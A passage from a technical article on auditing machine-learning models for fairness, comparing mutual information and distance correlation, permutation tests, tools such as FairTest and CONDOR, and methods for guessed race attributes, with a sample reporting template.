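The best penalty varies by dataset, even within one paper. In their main experiments, which also appear in the ICLR 2026 version, Yezi Liu and colleagues tested five penalties on four tabular datasets, once with sex and once with race as the sensitive attribute. Mutual information gave the smallest parity gap in all four tests on Adult and a newer census dataset for predicting income, and the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence gave the smallest in all four tests on COMPAS and a dataset about commuting times. For the opportunity gap, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence was best in seven tests and HSIC in one. They did not include distance covariance in these experiments.

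Results also depend on who runs the comparison. In the Adult comparison, maximal correlation left smaller gaps than distance covariance on both fairness measures, but accuracy was lower. In Huang and Liu's test on UTKFace, distance covariance left the smaller gaps, with slightly lower accuracy. FairDisCo, the distance covariance penalties and the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty each did best or nearly best in the papers that proposed them. Lee and colleagues compared only their own two penalties.

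Performance with several attributes is even less clear. Yezi Liu and colleagues compared four penalties on the Adult dataset, using four groups formed from sex and race and the same weight (λ = 0.5) for every penalty. The largest parity gap between any two groups was 24.1 points for the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, 25.5 for a rate-gap penalty and 26.2 for HSIC. None of them came close to demographic parity. Using equal weights also makes the comparison unfair, because the same λ can be strong for one measure and weak for another.

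Nearly all of these comparisons use yes-or-no predictions and a few groups. With two groups and a fixed overall approval rate, the mutual information, distance covariance and maximal correlation between decisions and group all increase with the gap between the groups' approval rates. Differences between the penalties then come mostly from λ, the use of probabilities instead of decisions, and how easy each penalty is to optimize. The measures differ most when the attribute is continuous, such as age, or when the output is a score or price. Among the fairness comparisons, only Lee and colleagues' COMPAS experiment included a continuous attribute, and it compared two versions of distance covariance.

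## Using the two measures to audit a model

An auditor measures a finished model and, unlike a developer who trains with a penalty, cannot change λ and try again. The auditor often has only a few hundred decisions to work from and may be unable to get more. The result also has to convince other people, such as a regulator or the model's owner. The auditor therefore has to show how uncertain the estimate is and what the same calculation gives for a model that treats the groups alike.

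Auditors commonly compute one fairness metric and compare it with a threshold. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and Bonchi, 2025) calls this practice brittle because it ignores sampling error and treats small groups like large ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) adds that it raises false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones, and proposes calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect for each group size. If approval rates are near 50% and the comparison group is very large, a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 20 percentage points when the smaller group has 50 members, or about 4 points when it has 1,000.

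For small groups, the 2025 paper replaces the usual interval with a Bayesian one. If a lender refuses all ten members of a group, the usual formula gives an approval rate of 0% with no uncertainty. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior runs from 0.2% to 28%.

### Using a classifier to audit scores

For continuous outputs such as premiums, an auditor can use the method of Steinberg and colleagues, which subtracts a classifier's log loss from the attribute's entropy. To get the same result, the auditor can divide the probability that the classifier gives to each person's actual group by that group's share of the sample, take the log, and average over everyone. If the sample is small, the auditor can use all of it by splitting it into ten parts, training the classifier on nine and testing it on the tenth, and repeating until each part has been left out once.

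To check equalized odds, the auditor trains two classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute, one from the true outcome and the other from both the true outcome and the model's output, then averages the log ratio of their probabilities. The method needs only outputs, outcomes and attributes, so it also works for human decisions.

Log loss revealed dependence that accuracy did not in both the loan example and one of the researchers' simulations. In the simulation, the two groups' scores had the same average error but different spreads. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each group) was 50%, no better than guessing, but mutual information was 8% of the attribute's entropy.

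### Extending the method to continuous attributes

A classifier needs groups, so it can't predict an attribute such as age in years. For equalized odds, Xi and Yu (2025, *FairReweighing*) handle such attributes with two linear regressions. One predicts the attribute from the true outcome, and the other predicts it from the true outcome and the model's output. They treat the prediction errors as normally distributed, so each regression gives a probability density for each person's actual attribute. They then average the log ratio of the two densities.

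If the auditor evaluates the regressions on the data used to fit them, this average simplifies to ln(σ₁/σ₂). Here σ₁ is the root-mean-square error without the model's output, and σ₂ is the error with it. For example, if the output reduces the error in predicting age from 15 years to 12, the estimate is ln(15/12) = 0.22 nats.

The method therefore detects only straight-line relationships. In the earlier example of the insurer that charges 20- and 60-year-olds a high premium and 40-year-olds a low one, a version of the method for demographic parity would give zero, while the distance correlation is 0.56. Distance correlation needs no model of how age relates to the output, so it is the safer choice for a continuous attribute.

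Xi and Yu also tested their measure on two-valued attributes, where they could compare it with the classifier method. Before correction for bias, the regressions gave 0.099 on the Communities and Crime data and the classifiers gave 0.191. On law school records the values were 0.028 and 0.056. Both measures fell when Xi and Yu applied bias-reduction methods, and they conclude from this that their measure works. The result shows that the two measures respond to the same changes, but it doesn't test whether the regressions detect curved patterns. The paper's formulas also conflict. In one, the first regression uses the model's output instead of the true outcome, which would measure sufficiency.

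### Whether different classifiers rank models alike

An auditor may want to know which of several models is fairest. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, tested whether the answer depends on the estimator. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets: about 20,000 law school records, 2,000 communities with their crime rates, and 1,300 people with their medical charges. They scored each model's fairness with several estimators and compared the rankings.

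The study used a density ratio, which Steinberg and colleagues had proposed alongside mutual information. This measure is the probability of an output in one group divided by its probability in the other, averaged over all people. It equals 1 when the output is independent of the group. In the loan example, dividing group A's probabilities by group B's gives 0.44 × 0.5/0.3 + 0.56 × 0.5/0.7 = 1.13.

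The table shows Spearman correlations between rankings for demographic parity. A value of 1 means two estimators put the 22 models in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Estimators compared | Law school | Crime | Medical charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression and lasso | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Ridge and Gaussian kernel | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
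| Ridge and polynomial kernel | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian and polynomial kernels | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| Logistic regression and direct ratio estimation | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Logistic regression, ridge and lasso are all linear classifiers. With a single score as input they are almost the same method, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right. The kernel classifiers can fit curves, and their rankings were often unrelated to the linear ones. With 22 models, a correlation between about −0.42 and 0.42 is compatible with no relationship. Two of the correlations between the two kernels are significantly negative, so auditors using different kernels could have reached nearly opposite conclusions. The correlations between logistic regression and the polynomial kernel also differed between two of the paper's tables. They were 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 in one and 0.04, −0.65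 and 0.23 in the other.

Almajed and colleagues trace part of the problem to extreme probabilities. With groups of equal size, raising a person's predicted probability from 0.9990 to 0.9999 raises their ratio from 999 to 9,999. For one model on the crime data, 112 communities had probabilities above 0.999, and the measure was 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.999, 0.99 and 0.9 lowered it to 46.17, 8.19 and 0.94. The strictest cap brought the measure close to 1, which would normally suggest independence, even though the uncapped value indicated extreme dependence.

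They also generated 40 datasets with known true ratios, moving the two groups' averages further apart each time. When the groups were furthest apart, the logistic regression estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true values, compared with −0.21 for the polynomial kernel. The groups were normally distributed with equal spread, which favoured linear classifiers because they have exactly the right form for such data. A cap of 0.99 made the estimators agree much better on these artificial data but had mixed effects on the real data.

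The study did not test mutual information, and only part of its result applies to it. Mutual information uses the logarithm of the classifier's probability, so with equal groups, the same rise from 0.9990 to 0.9999 adds only 0.0009 nats to a person's contribution. Confident mistakes still matter, because the contribution falls from −6.2 to −8.5 nats if that person belongs to the other group. Steinberg and colleagues likewise found mutual information more numerically robust than the density ratio.

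Different classifiers detect different patterns, which affects both measures but is easier to manage with mutual information. Its estimates on new people are too low on average, so an auditor can try several classifiers on one part of the data, choose the one with the highest value, and report its value on the rest. With distance correlation, errors in the density ratio can raise or lower the estimate, so the highest value is not necessarily the most accurate.

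### Permutation tests

The permutation test described earlier for distance correlation also works for mutual information. The auditor shuffles the attribute among the people, for example 999 times, and recomputes the measure after each shuffle. To get the p-value, the auditor counts the shuffles that gave a value at least as high as the original data did, adds 1, and divides by the number of shuffles plus 1. Adding 1 counts the original data as one of the arrangements, so 999 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.001.

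For distance correlation, the auditor computes and centres the two distance tables once, then reorders the rows and columns of the attribute's table for each shuffle. If the auditor estimates mutual information with a classifier, shuffling all the data requires retraining the classifier each time. It is faster to train it once on half of the people and shuffle only the attributes of the other half. Normalising either measure by the usual formulas doesn't change the p-value, because shuffling leaves the divisors the same.

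A very small sample can establish little, even when the score identifies the group perfectly, as it does for the four applicants with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. There are six ways to assign two of them to each group, and two of the six separate the high scores from the low ones, so the p-value is 2/6 = 0.33.

To check equalized odds with a yes-or-no outcome, the auditor shuffles attributes only among people with the same true outcome. The auditor should also restrict the shuffling when records come in sets. In the experiment with 4,000 variants of 100 résumés, an auditor should shuffle attributes only among variants of the same résumé, because those variants resemble each other for reasons unrelated to ethnicity or gender.

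### Why a p-value is not a size of effect

With yes-or-no decisions and two groups, an auditor can use a chi-square approximation to get an approximate p-value without shuffling. The statistic for mutual information is G = 2nI, where n is the number of people and I is the plug-in estimate in nats. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The corresponding statistic for distance correlation, n × dCor², is almost equal to G.

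| | Approval rates of 50% and 49.5%, equal groups | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Gap | 0.5 points | 20 points |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0000125 | 0.0175 |
| Distance correlation | 0.005 | 0.185 |
| G | 25 | 1.75 |
| p-value | 0.0000006 | 0.19 |

A half-point gap is highly significant in the first case, but a 20-point gap in the second could easily be due to chance. The p-value depends on the sample size as well as the gap, so it doesn't measure how unequal the treatment is. An auditor would need about 225 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the loan example.

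### FairTest

*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015), an early audit tool, had the same problem with realistic data. It reports a p-value, an interval for mutual information and a table of counts. It divides mutual information by the smaller of the two entropies, H(S) or H(Ŷ).

They simulated a pricing scheme like that of Staples, an office retailer, which gave discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's shop. Using census data for 494,436 people, they compared customers with incomes below and above $50,000:

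| Population | Paid the high price, lower income | Paid the high price, higher income | Normalised mutual information (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.1% | 5.7% | 0.0001–0.0005 |
| White Californians | 7.8% | 4.4% | 0.005–0.020 |
| Black men in New York | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.004–0.098 |

The p-value for the whole population was about 3 in 10 billion, although the gap was only half a point. The gaps were much larger in the two subgroups. The last interval is wide because that subgroup had only 2,198 people.

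FairTest finds such subgroups by repeatedly splitting the population on the feature that most increases the measured dependence. Searching and testing on the same people would exaggerate the result, so the software searches in one part of the data, tests in another, and corrects for the number of tests. Without a correction, testing a perfectly fair model on 1,024 groups at the 5% level would produce about 51 false alarms.

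For numerical outputs, Tramèr and colleagues chose Pearson correlation because it is easier to interpret, though they acknowledge that zero correlation doesn't establish independence. They designed their tool for honest developers, and it isn't meant to catch companies that deliberately hide unequal treatment.

### Auditing a ranking with distance correlation

*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) uses distance correlation to audit a ranking of people when the auditor can't query the system that produced it. Its method, CONDOR, checks whether the ranking depends on a sensitive attribute among people with the same task-relevant features, such as qualifications.

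CONDOR first measures how similar each pair of people is in features, attribute and rank. It uses a regression to remove whatever the features explain about the attribute and the rank, turns the remaining similarities into distances, and computes the distance correlation. To get a p-value, it fits a model that predicts the attribute from the features, draws 1,000 new sets of attributes from that model, and counts how often they give a distance correlation at least as high as the real attributes do. Shuffling the attributes would be wrong because it would also break their link to the features.

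The researchers planted influences of varying strength in rankings based on the Adult and COMPAS data. CONDOR detected stronger influences more reliably, but a nearest-neighbour estimate of conditional mutual information did not. This is a weakness of that estimator on mixed data, not of mutual information in general. When the researchers replaced the attribute with random noise, CONDOR correctly found no influence, while a kernel test and a simpler version of distance correlation wrongly reported one.

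CONDOR's advantage over the kernel test probably comes from how it calculates the p-value. It uses squared distances, and double centring turns these back into multiples of the centred similarities, so its score is the same as the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which the kernel test uses.

On five real datasets, CONDOR found no influence for most attributes and a direct influence of race in Adult. The rankings came from recorded outcomes, so the finding concerns people's incomes in 1994, not how a model treated them. A "direct" influence can also come from a legitimate feature that the auditor didn't record. The researchers warn that scores from different datasets are not directly comparable, and they use the p-value to decide whether there is an influence, which brings back the problem of sample size.

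### Texts and representations

An auditor can apply the classifier method directly to texts. Distance correlation first requires an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, and the result depends on what information that model preserves.

Recent studies more often report how well a classifier recovers the attribute. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) examines language models that summarise clinical records and finds that the result depends on which of a model's vectors the auditor tests. A method for hiding gender made gender harder to recover from the vector for the last token (a word or part of a word), but it remained highly predictable from the average of the vectors for all tokens. In another test, even after the method was applied to the vectors, a classifier could infer a sensitive attribute from the generated summaries better than chance. An auditor who tests one vector therefore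 learns little about another vector or about the text.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports mutual information alongside a classifier's accuracy. It uses the neural estimator MINE to measure how much each language-model agent's output representation reveals about a sensitive attribute that only that agent can see. The calculation is the same as in a fairness audit, although the purpose here is privacy.

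Mutual information can also help an auditor check the bias test. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) uses it to find which parts of a bias test, including the names, pronouns, sentence templates and target groups, affect a language model's scores. If the choice of template matters as much as the group, the score partly reflects the wording.

An audit of outputs can miss dependence that appears only inside the model. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, changed a language model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken concepts such as gender, and observed how its decisions changed in four simulated high-stakes tasks. They found substantial dependence on protected attributes even where tests of inputs and outputs had suggested little or none. Their method requires access to the model's internals,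 and it measures how decisions respond to a concept rather than how they are distributed among real people.

An auditor can also examine a model's explanations. Ferrara describes a classifier that predicts a person's group from how much each feature contributed to the model's decision. It can detect a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel in the output. However, if two groups have different incomes, the contributions of income will usually differ even when the model applies the same rule to everyone.

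### Missing or guessed attributes

Companies and government agencies often don't record people's race. A common substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and address. Treating these estimates as people's actual race can greatly understate the dependence between a model's outputs and race.

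Suppose the guess is a 50% chance of belonging to group B for half of the lender's applicants and a 10% chance for the other half. The average guess is 30%, which matches group B's share of applicants. If approval depends only on a person's actual group, the lender approves 40% of the first half and 48% of the second. Mutual information with the decision is then 0.003 nats for the guess, compared with 0.0175 nats for the actual group, and distance correlation is 0.08 for the guess, compared with 0.185 for the actual group.

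The error can also make the measured dependence too high. If the lender uses addresses in its decisions, approval may depend more strongly on guessed race than on people's actual race.

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the true gap in rates between groups using guesses of everyone's attributes and the actual attributes of a small subset. The method uses two estimates of the gap. The first compares the groups' average decisions, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to each group. The second is the slope of a line fitted to the decisions against those probabilities. In the example, the first estimate is 3.8 points and the second is 20 points, which is the true gap.

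The true gap lies between the two estimates if the decision's covariance with the actual group, among people with the same guess, has the same sign as its covariance with the guess within each actual group. The auditor checks both signs in the labelled subset. On voter records and COMPAS, the resulting bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from an earlier method. These bounds apply to rate gaps, so an auditor who wants mutual information has to convert them using the group shares and the overall approval rate.

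Auditors can realistically obtain such data. Elzayn and colleagues describe how Meta combined BISG with voluntary surveys after a lawsuit over housing advertisements, and how researchers studying US tax audits matched some taxpayers to voter records that included race.

An auditor may also be wrong about who uses a system. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that imperfect knowledge of a platform's users can bias the measured distance between groups. Collecting more data from the wrong population doesn't remove that bias.

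### What to report

An auditor can make a result easier to check by following these steps:

1. Name the output, the attribute and the population, and give the number of people in each group. For a representation, specify the exact vector.
2. State the estimator and its settings, including the classifier or the encoding of categories, and choose them before looking at the test data.
3. Give the estimate with an interval. For a classifier-based estimate, the spread of the individual log ratios on new people gives a standard error.
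4. Give the average and the 95th percentile of the measure under shuffled attributes, along with the p-value.
5. Give each group's rate and the gaps between groups, with intervals, and mark the groups that are too small for a conclusion.

For a sample of 1,000 people with exactly the rates of the loan example, the first part of the report would look like this:

| | Mutual information (nats) | Distance correlation |
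|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.0175 | 0.185 |
| 95% interval | 0.006 to 0.029 | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| Average under shuffling | 0.0005 | 0.025 |
| 95th percentile under shuffling | 0.0019 | 0.062 |
| p-value (999 shuffles) | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The second part would give approval rates of 50% for the 700 people in group A (interval 46% to 54%) and 30% for the 300 in group B (25% to 35%). The gap is 20 points, with an interval from 14 to 26. For a score without a fixed cut-off, the auditor can report the gap at several plausible cut-offs, and for a premium, the difference in euros. If the attribute is continuous, a plot of the average output against age can replace the group rates.
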